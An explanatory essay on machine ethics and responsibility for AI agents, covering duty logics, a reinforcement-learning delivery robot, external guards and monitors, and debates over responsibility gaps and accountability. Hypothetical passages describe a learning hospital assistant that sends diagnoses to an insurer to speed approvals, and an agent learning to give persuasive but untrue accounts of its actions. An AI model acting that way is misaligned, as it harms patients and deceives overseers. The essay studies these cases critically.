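Wiegel's compromise is to label each plan with the situation it may bring about, so that the agent can compare this with a list of bad outcomes. Nobody then has to list every method of killing or lying. But the agent has to predict the outcome, and Wiegel regards the knowledge this requires as the hardest part of the project. He therefore recommends starting with narrow fields such as hospitals, where designers can classify the possible acts themselves.

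He also points out that prohibitions are harder to program than duties. Saving a life takes only one method that works, whereas a ban on killing fails if it covers only 99 methods out of 100. Similarly, the duty to inform the family doctor requires only one working channel, but the rule about the insurer has to cover every channel.

One of the propositions Wiegel defended with his thesis is that combined modal logics, like the one above, are excellent for describing moral behaviour but "of little use in implementing" it. This seems right for the hospital assistant. The formula makes the duty precise enough to discuss, but most of the work of implementing it is deciding which real messages count as informing someone.

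### Conflicting duties, side effects and other agents' plans

Duties can conflict even in a small domain. If a patient asks the hospital not to tell the family doctor about a diagnosis, the assistant has a duty to inform the doctor and a duty to respect the patient's wish. In Wiegel's design, somebody has to add a rule to decide such cases.

Side effects are harder to catch, because the check covers only the consequences the designers recorded. Suppose the family doctor's practice shares its mailbox with a billing firm that reports to the insurer. The plan "send the result to the practice" passes the check even though the insurer may learn the result, because the plan's only recorded consequence is that the doctor learns it. Wiegel would like each plan to include an assessment of its own consequences, but thinks designers can do this only partly in advance.

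A plan may also call another agent's plan. For example, the assistant asks a booking agent to arrange a follow-up appointment, and the booking agent tells the insurer the diagnosis to get payment approved. None of the assistant's own steps informs the insurer. Wiegel and van den Berg leave this problem unsolved, which is a serious gap because hospital programs depend on one another for almost everything.

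One possible remedy in the thesis is to turn the information itself into an agent that controls who may receive it. The restrictions would then travel with the diagnosis from one program to the next. Wiegel acknowledges that this requires making the data inseparable from the control, which is technically difficult. Every program that handled the diagnosis would have to cooperate, and a clerk could still read it from a screen and type it into an e-mail.

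### A delivery robot that learns its priorities

Later researchers have tried to let agents learn how to rank their duties. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tested this with a simulated delivery robot. The robot learned to move by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that includes Q-learning. To deliver a package, it has to cross a narrow bridge, where it might push a person into the water. Another person might fall in from the shore and will drown without help.

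The robot's moral rules are defaults, which apply unless a higher-ranked rule overrides them. For example, a person on the bridge is a reason not to push, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. When the robot breaks a duty, a "moral judge", which in these tests is another program, names the duty and the reason for it. The robot then adds the corresponding rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it had followed instead.

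This judge taught the robot to put rescue first. Dargasz considers that defensible as long as the judge doesn't know how quickly people drown or how likely a collision is to push someone into the water. Separate neural networks handle delivery, rescue and the prediction of dangerous moves. A filter blocks moves that would push someone, unless the duty to rescue has overridden the rule against pushing.

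For comparison, Dargasz trained a second robot without explicit rules. It received a single score for deliveries, rescues and pushes, weighted so that the moral part always outweighed the delivery. Each robot completed 1,000 test runs:

| | Reason-based robot | Single-score robot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with a person in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
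| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based robot made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery, which ended the run, before anyone fell in. The single-score robot had learned where the person would fall and went there to wait. The difference in rescues therefore doesn't mean that the reason-based robot left people to drown.

The 44 pushes are more revealing, because the reason-based robot detected a conflict between its duties in exactly 44 runs and did what the judge had taught it. The other robot waited one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reached the water in time. Ranking its duties had led the reason-based robot to make a sacrifice that a short wait could have avoided.

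Dargasz then started every run in the middle of such a conflict and made the outcomes uncertain. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water, and anyone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 runs, the robot pushed 456 people into the water and arrived in time for 761 rescues. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it still pushed in 450 people but made only 413 rescues. A fixed ranking may be reasonable for a judge who doesn't know these odds, but a hospital or a delivery company would soon learn them from its own records.

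The robot had trained with a person always standing on the left-hand of two bridges. In another test, Dargasz moved this person to the right-hand bridge, and the robot pushed people 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. Its rule against pushing hadn't changed, but the network that predicted dangerous moves no longer recognised the danger. A better rule would not have solved this, because the problem was again one of classifying acts.

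With a retrained danger network, the robot pushed nobody but completed only 586 deliveries, because it kept trying to use the blocked bridge. It also needed a retrained delivery network. Separate parts still make repairs easier. When people began falling in at a different place, both robots mostly failed to rescue them. Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network of the reason-based robot, whereas the single-score robot needed a new weighting and complete retraining.

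### Constraints inside and outside the agent

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) move the moral rules out of the agent and into modules around it. A moral module determines which kinds of act are permissible, the agent proposes an act, and a guard blocks the act if it isn't one of the permitted kinds. The agent can be almost any program, including a language model.

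The example is an imaginary therapy assistant with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and the assistant has no rule about emergencies, so it does nothing. The guard approves this because the assistant has disclosed no private data. A human adviser then objects, and the moral module adds a duty to report foreseeable harm, which ranks above privacy.

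The paramedic faced the same kind of gap in the rules, and here the correction comes only after the failure. The new rule also leaves a gap. If the patient adds that nobody should intervene, the duty to report conflicts with the duty to follow his wishes, and no rule ranks one above the other. The moral module permits both, so the language model decides, although the design was meant to separate moral questions from the model's other decisions.

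The guard is still useful. For example, if the assistant decides to report the danger, the guard can check that the number the assistant is about to call belongs to an emergency service. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, but they illustrate the full design only with invented scenarios. They have not yet measured how reliable the design is or how much it slows the agent down.

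A guard that takes its rules from the moral module has the same omissions as the module. A pre-trade limit is more independent because it checks an order against its own figures, whatever the agent's reasons were. But it uses little information about the context and can only block actions. Likewise, a filter on outgoing messages cannot make a hospital assistant inform the family doctor.

The hospital could therefore put a filter outside the assistant to block all messages to insurers unless the patient has consented. The filter would also cover the booking agent. The assistant would keep the duty to inform, since it has the information to decide which doctor needs to know what. A separate monitoring program could compare new diagnoses with delivery receipts each day and alert the staff when a family doctor has not been told about one.

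## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Suppose the hospital's data assistant breaks its rules by sending a patient's diagnosis to an insurer. The patient may ask who is to blame, who will pay compensation and who has to explain the error. These are questions about responsibility, liability and accountability respectively, and the answers may be three different people.

| | Meaning | Possible answer in the hospital |
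|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | It is fair to blame or praise someone for the outcome | A technician who saw the insurer's address on the mailing list and left it there |
| Liability | The law makes someone pay or accept a penalty | The hospital, perhaps even if none of its staff was careless |
| Accountability | Someone has to explain and justify what happened to a party that can demand this and act on the answer | The head of patient records, to the regulator |

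People can bear a loss without being to blame for it, as Knight Capital's shareholders did. A court can also attribute a program's act to a company without deciding whether anybody acted wrongly, as in B2C2 v Quoine. Philosophers have mostly argued about responsibility, rather than about who bears the loss or to whom the law attributes the act.

### Cause, knowledge and control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have helped cause the outcome, been able to know what might follow, and been free to act differently.

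Computers can make all three harder to establish. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability, and perhaps none would have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. One operator testified that the machine often showed cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety. She had got used to ignoring them, so although she was the person closest to the harm, she didn't realise the machine was about to give an overdose.

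Automation can also move control from one person to another. An official used to decide whether a speeding driver deserved a warning. When a camera and a program issue the ticket, the managers and programmers who turned the law into code make that decision instead. An investigator who questions only the person nearest the machine may wrongly conclude that nobody had any control.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

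Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can leave nobody with enough control. He starts from the usual division of responsibility for a machine. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible while it behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The argument then runs as follows:

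1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast, has better information than a person or would cost too much to watch.
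4. For some of the harm that such machines cause, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The manufacturer also can't remove all such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. He thinks society can't do without these machines, because simple fixed programs can't handle tasks such as running 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

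The best reply is that someone can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict the particular accident. Suppose tests show that the lift strands someone for half an hour once in 50,000 trips. In a building with 5,000 trips a day, this will happen about every ten days. The building's manager can't predict who will be stranded, but can have a fixed rule added to send the nearest free lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias objects that a statistic doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. The same reasoning applies to a manager who knew the error rate and did nothing.

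This reply doesn't close the gap completely, because some harm will occur even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. But that is also true of machines that don't learn. Matthias himself gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that doesn't learn and is steered by a technician on Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the technician steers the vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

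Five years later, *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility for such machines, meant to avoid the question of whether they have minds.

### Floridi and Sanders: evil without blame

A dog can damage a neighbour's property, and its owner can train it not to do so again, but few people would call the dog morally responsible. Similarly, Floridi and Sanders (2004) hold in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that some programs can be sources of good or evil, and in that sense moral agents, without being responsible for what they do.

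Their argument relies on levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features that an observer takes into account when describing a system. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

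Suppose a pricing program uses Q-learning and sometimes changes its price unprompted. A customer sees only the prices. The program matches a rival's price cut in March but undercuts the rival in June, so at the level of what the customer sees, it has changed its rules. The programmer also sees the table of Q-values and the formula that updates it. At this level, the formula is the rule and hasn't changed, so the program isn't adaptable and doesn't count as an agent.

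Morality then works like a threshold on the features being considered. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Suppose a trading agent must never account for more than 10% of the trading volume in any minute. If its share is 4%, 9% and 12% in three successive minutes, it is evil because the third share exceeds the limit.

The argument has three premises: some programs are agents at a suitable level of abstraction, their actions can respect or violate a moral threshold, and neither condition requires free will, mental states or responsibility. If all three are true, a program can be morally good or evil without being responsible.

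By holding a program accountable, Floridi and Sanders mean correcting it, not demanding an explanation. One practical advantage is that people can modify or delete a harmful program without first finding a culprit, and have less reason to blame someone just because they need a name. The EU's market-abuse rules have a similar advantage because they don't depend on intent.

The most serious objection is that this approach draws attention away from the people behind the program. People chose the 10% limit and decided to run the agent. If the owner deletes the agent for breaking the limit, they can start a copy the next day. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, mentions the related worry that people may use a machine's moral status to evade their own responsibility. He himself objects to treating computers as moral agents because they process data without grasping its meaning. This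 is a reason not to hold a program responsible, but Floridi and Sanders can accept it because they don't require understanding for moral agency.

The level of abstraction also affects who is held responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, contrasts the user's view with the designer's. It concludes that an agent whose controlling table nobody can modify is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This seems right for fixed programs, because otherwise a firm could turn its program into a moral agent just by hiding the code.

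### Johnson: designer, artefact and user

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, denies that a computer system can be a moral agent but also denies that it is morally neutral. She begins with five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action:

1. The agent has mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause this behaviour.
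4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on someone or something that can be harmed or helped.

Johnson argues that computers cannot meet the first condition but can meet the last four, although the internal states that cause their behavior are of a different kind. She illustrates the first condition with John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something terrible, and both see a gun. Only John shoots, because only he forms the intention to, and Johnson attributes this difference to human freedom. She concludes that a computer, which lacks this freedom, can never be a moral agent by itself.

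But people design a computer system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and other people put it to use. The system therefore reflects the purposes of both groups, and Johnson wants us to judge the designer, the artefact and the user together. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

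This account also applies to programs that learn. Johnson imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns to do so more efficiently. Even if its designer and user no longer know exactly how it works, it learns only in the way it was programmed to. They are taking a risk by not knowing, and they still have a part in the result.

Her claim that computers can never be moral agents is stronger than her argument supports. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and that we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it in the morally relevant way. This justifies doubting that computers could be moral agents, but not ruling it out. Even if a future program had free will, that would not excuse the designers of today's programs.

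A more damaging objection is that judging three parties together doesn't tell us how to divide the blame. Asking what each could have changed helps. The designer could have made a mine that disarmed itself after a month, and the soldiers could have mapped the minefield and had it cleared. If a treaty had required self-disarming mines and the designer had ignored it, most of the blame would shift to the designer.

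### Designing agents so that people can be responsible

Johnson later worked with Merel Noorman on a project about artificial agents, which led to *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017). In it, they reply to Matthias that a responsibility gap would result from human decisions, not from the complexity of the technology. They argue that whether anyone can be responsible for an agent depends on its design and on social practices, such as job descriptions, training and the law, and that people decide on both. People can therefore prevent a gap, and if one appears, it will be because they released agents without knowing how these would behave and without making anyone responsible.

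Johnson and Noorman recommend dealing with responsibility early in development, because the design may rule out some options later. For example, developers can build in a recorder that helps investigators reconstruct an accident. Johnson and Noorman also want claims about autonomy to be specific. A drone that can take off, land and navigate by itself in normal conditions may still need an operator in abnormal ones, and that operator has to know the state of the aircraft at all times.

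When a hospital uses a mobile robot to deliver remote care, the engineers are responsible for testing it, the hospital for training the staff who operate it, and the buyers for checking that it fits the hospital's procedures. Listing these duties in advance makes it much harder for any of them to claim later that a problem was someone else's job.

But naming a responsible person doesn't give that person control. A hospital could appoint a nurse to answer for the robot while giving her no training and no way to stop it. Blaming her for a collision would be as unfair as Matthias says, even if her contract made her responsible. The proposal works only if the person has enough information, time and authority, including the authority to refuse to use the agent. If those conditions are met, it is the most useful of the four positions, because people can act on it before anyone is harmed.

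### A program that failed and a program that learned

Suppose that the hospital tries two versions of its data assistant. In the fixed version, a programmer has entered the insurer's address where the family doctor's should be. The learning version is supposed to get follow-up appointments approved quickly. It discovers that approvals come sooner when it sends the insurer the diagnosis, and starts doing this regularly. The four positions lead to different verdicts:

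| Position | Fixed version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The programmer is responsible | Perhaps nobody is |
| Floridi and Sanders | The program isn't a moral agent, because it can't change its rules | The program is a source of evil, and somebody should correct or delete it |
| Johnson | Judge the programmer, the program and the hospital together | Do the same, and count the use of an unpredictable program as a risk |
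| Johnson and Noorman | Ask who had the job of testing the program | Ask also who had the job of checking what it learned |

The difference between the two versions is smaller than Matthias suggests. In the learning version, the mistake is in the choice of goal rather than in a line of code. Anyone who rewards a program for quick approvals should ask what it might do to get them. A test with invented patients could have revealed the disclosures.

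Even if nobody could have foreseen the first disclosure, a complaint about it would alert the hospital to the problem. If the hospital then leaves the program running, somebody is to blame for the tenth disclosure. A responsibility gap caused by the program's learning can therefore be temporary, as long as somebody reads the complaints. A hospital that avoids reading them is to blame for its own ignorance, although the law isn't always so strict.

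Programs that don't learn can also surprise their makers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment and lost control of it because it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Few people had experience with worms at the time, so it's debatable whether he was negligent, but a programmer today couldn't use that excuse. People ought to know more about a type of program as others gain experience with it, whether or not the program learns.

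### One owner and 400 owners

Suppose 400 trading agents each sell 100 shares of a rarely traded company after the same bad news, and the price collapses. If one investor owns all the agents, that investor can know they might sell 40,000 shares at once and can compare this number with the waiting buy orders. The investor meets all three conditions of responsibility.

With 400 owners, none of the conditions clearly holds. If any one owner had not placed an order, the others would still have sold 39,900 shares, and the price would have fallen almost as far. No owner knows what the others hold or controls their agents. This gap can occur even if every agent follows a fixed rule, so the number of owners seems to be a bigger problem for responsibility than the agents' ability to learn. The dispute after the Iberian blackout was difficult for a similar reason.

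Floridi has since tried to deal with such cases, which he calls distributed moral actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would start from the harm to the victims, identify the agents that helped to cause it and adjust their behaviour, whatever anyone intended. This is a sensible way to prevent the harm from recurring but a poor basis for blame, since each owner's action would have been harmless on its own. The moral threshold also has to apply to the group, because every order in this example would stay within a threshold that allowed each agent to sell up to 1,000 shares at a time.

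Johnson's approach is helpful here. The 400 users' agents may all run on the same company's model and send their orders through the same broker. The broker can see the total orders, so it is the natural party to have the duty of limiting them. If it has this duty and neglects it, it is responsible for the crash in a way that no single owner is. If nobody has the duty, the question is why the regulator or the exchange never assigned it.

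### Programs that give and demand accounts

The gap Matthias described concerns blame. Santoni de Sio (2021) distinguishes this culpability gap from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. If a hospital paid compensation but could not tell the patient why the assistant disclosed the diagnosis, a gap in accountability would remain.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what it would take for programs to explain their own conduct and to demand explanations from others. Accountability has no single agreed meaning, and a review the paper cites found 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations. Cranefield and Oren treat it as a relationship in which one party can require an account from another, with three phases. First the party that acted reports what it did, then the two discuss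 the report, and finally the party that asked for it reaches a judgement. The result may be a correction, compensation, a sanction or a new rule to prevent a repetition.

In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies hours late during a rescue operation after an earthquake. It explains that it changed its route to make way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot answers that its rule allows this only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the minimum age to one hour.

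The operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpones their maintenance. A few days later, several of them fail. The operator then has to answer to a supervisor for not consulting a technician, so in this design the people who gave the orders can be held accountable.

To take part in such exchanges, a program would need abilities that go well beyond keeping a log:

| Stage | Program that gives the account | Program that demands it |
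|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Chooses a plan that it can justify later | Sets a standard for acceptable results |
| During the task | Records the relevant facts, its options, its reasons and the results | Watches for results below the standard |
| After a poor result | Selects the records that answer the question | Finds out who was responsible and decides whether an inquiry is worth the cost |
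| Discussion | Answers questions about why it acted and what would have changed its decision | Asks these questions and checks the answers |
| Judgement | Changes its plans or rules if required | Decides on a remedy |

Agents shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport, the passenger can't reasonably complain about a 25-minute trip. A 31-minute trip falls short, but an inquiry may be worthwhile only if the passenger missed an expensive flight. The program that asks an agent to explain a failure must also avoid remedies that burden every agent, such as making 100 robots file a report because one took a wrong turn.

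Most of this remains a proposal. Cranefield and Oren describe work by Baldoni and colleagues, who have built agents that can report a sequence of events and combine reports on smaller tasks into one. But that system assumes the agents share a view of the task and that a single report is enough. Researchers still don't know how a program should choose what to record, summarise it for a person or decide whether following best practice excuses a failure. Cranefield and Oren suggest testing these abilities in a simulated disaster, but nobody has built the simulation yet. They also think language models could help with the discussion and the judgement, but that researchers first need to test this and reduce the models' tendency to invent facts.

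It is harder to tell whether the account is true. A language model that sends an order can give a convincing reason for it that had nothing to do with why it sent the order. An independent record, such as a broker's log, can show what the agent did but not why. A penalty can change the behaviour of a program designed to avoid penalties, even though some philosophers argue that punishing a computer makes no sense because it can't suffer. But sanctions may also make it harder to tell whether an account is true. If a learning agent loses points whenever its account fails to satisfy the person asking, it may learn to give more persuasive accounts instead of acting better.

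Even if a program truthfully explained why it acted, it wouldn't be responsible in Johnson's sense, and its principal would still be responsible. If anything, the explanation would add to the principal's responsibility. If the hospital's assistant reported that it had sent the diagnosis to the insurer because this sped up approvals, the hospital would know what to change and would have no excuse if the assistant did it again.
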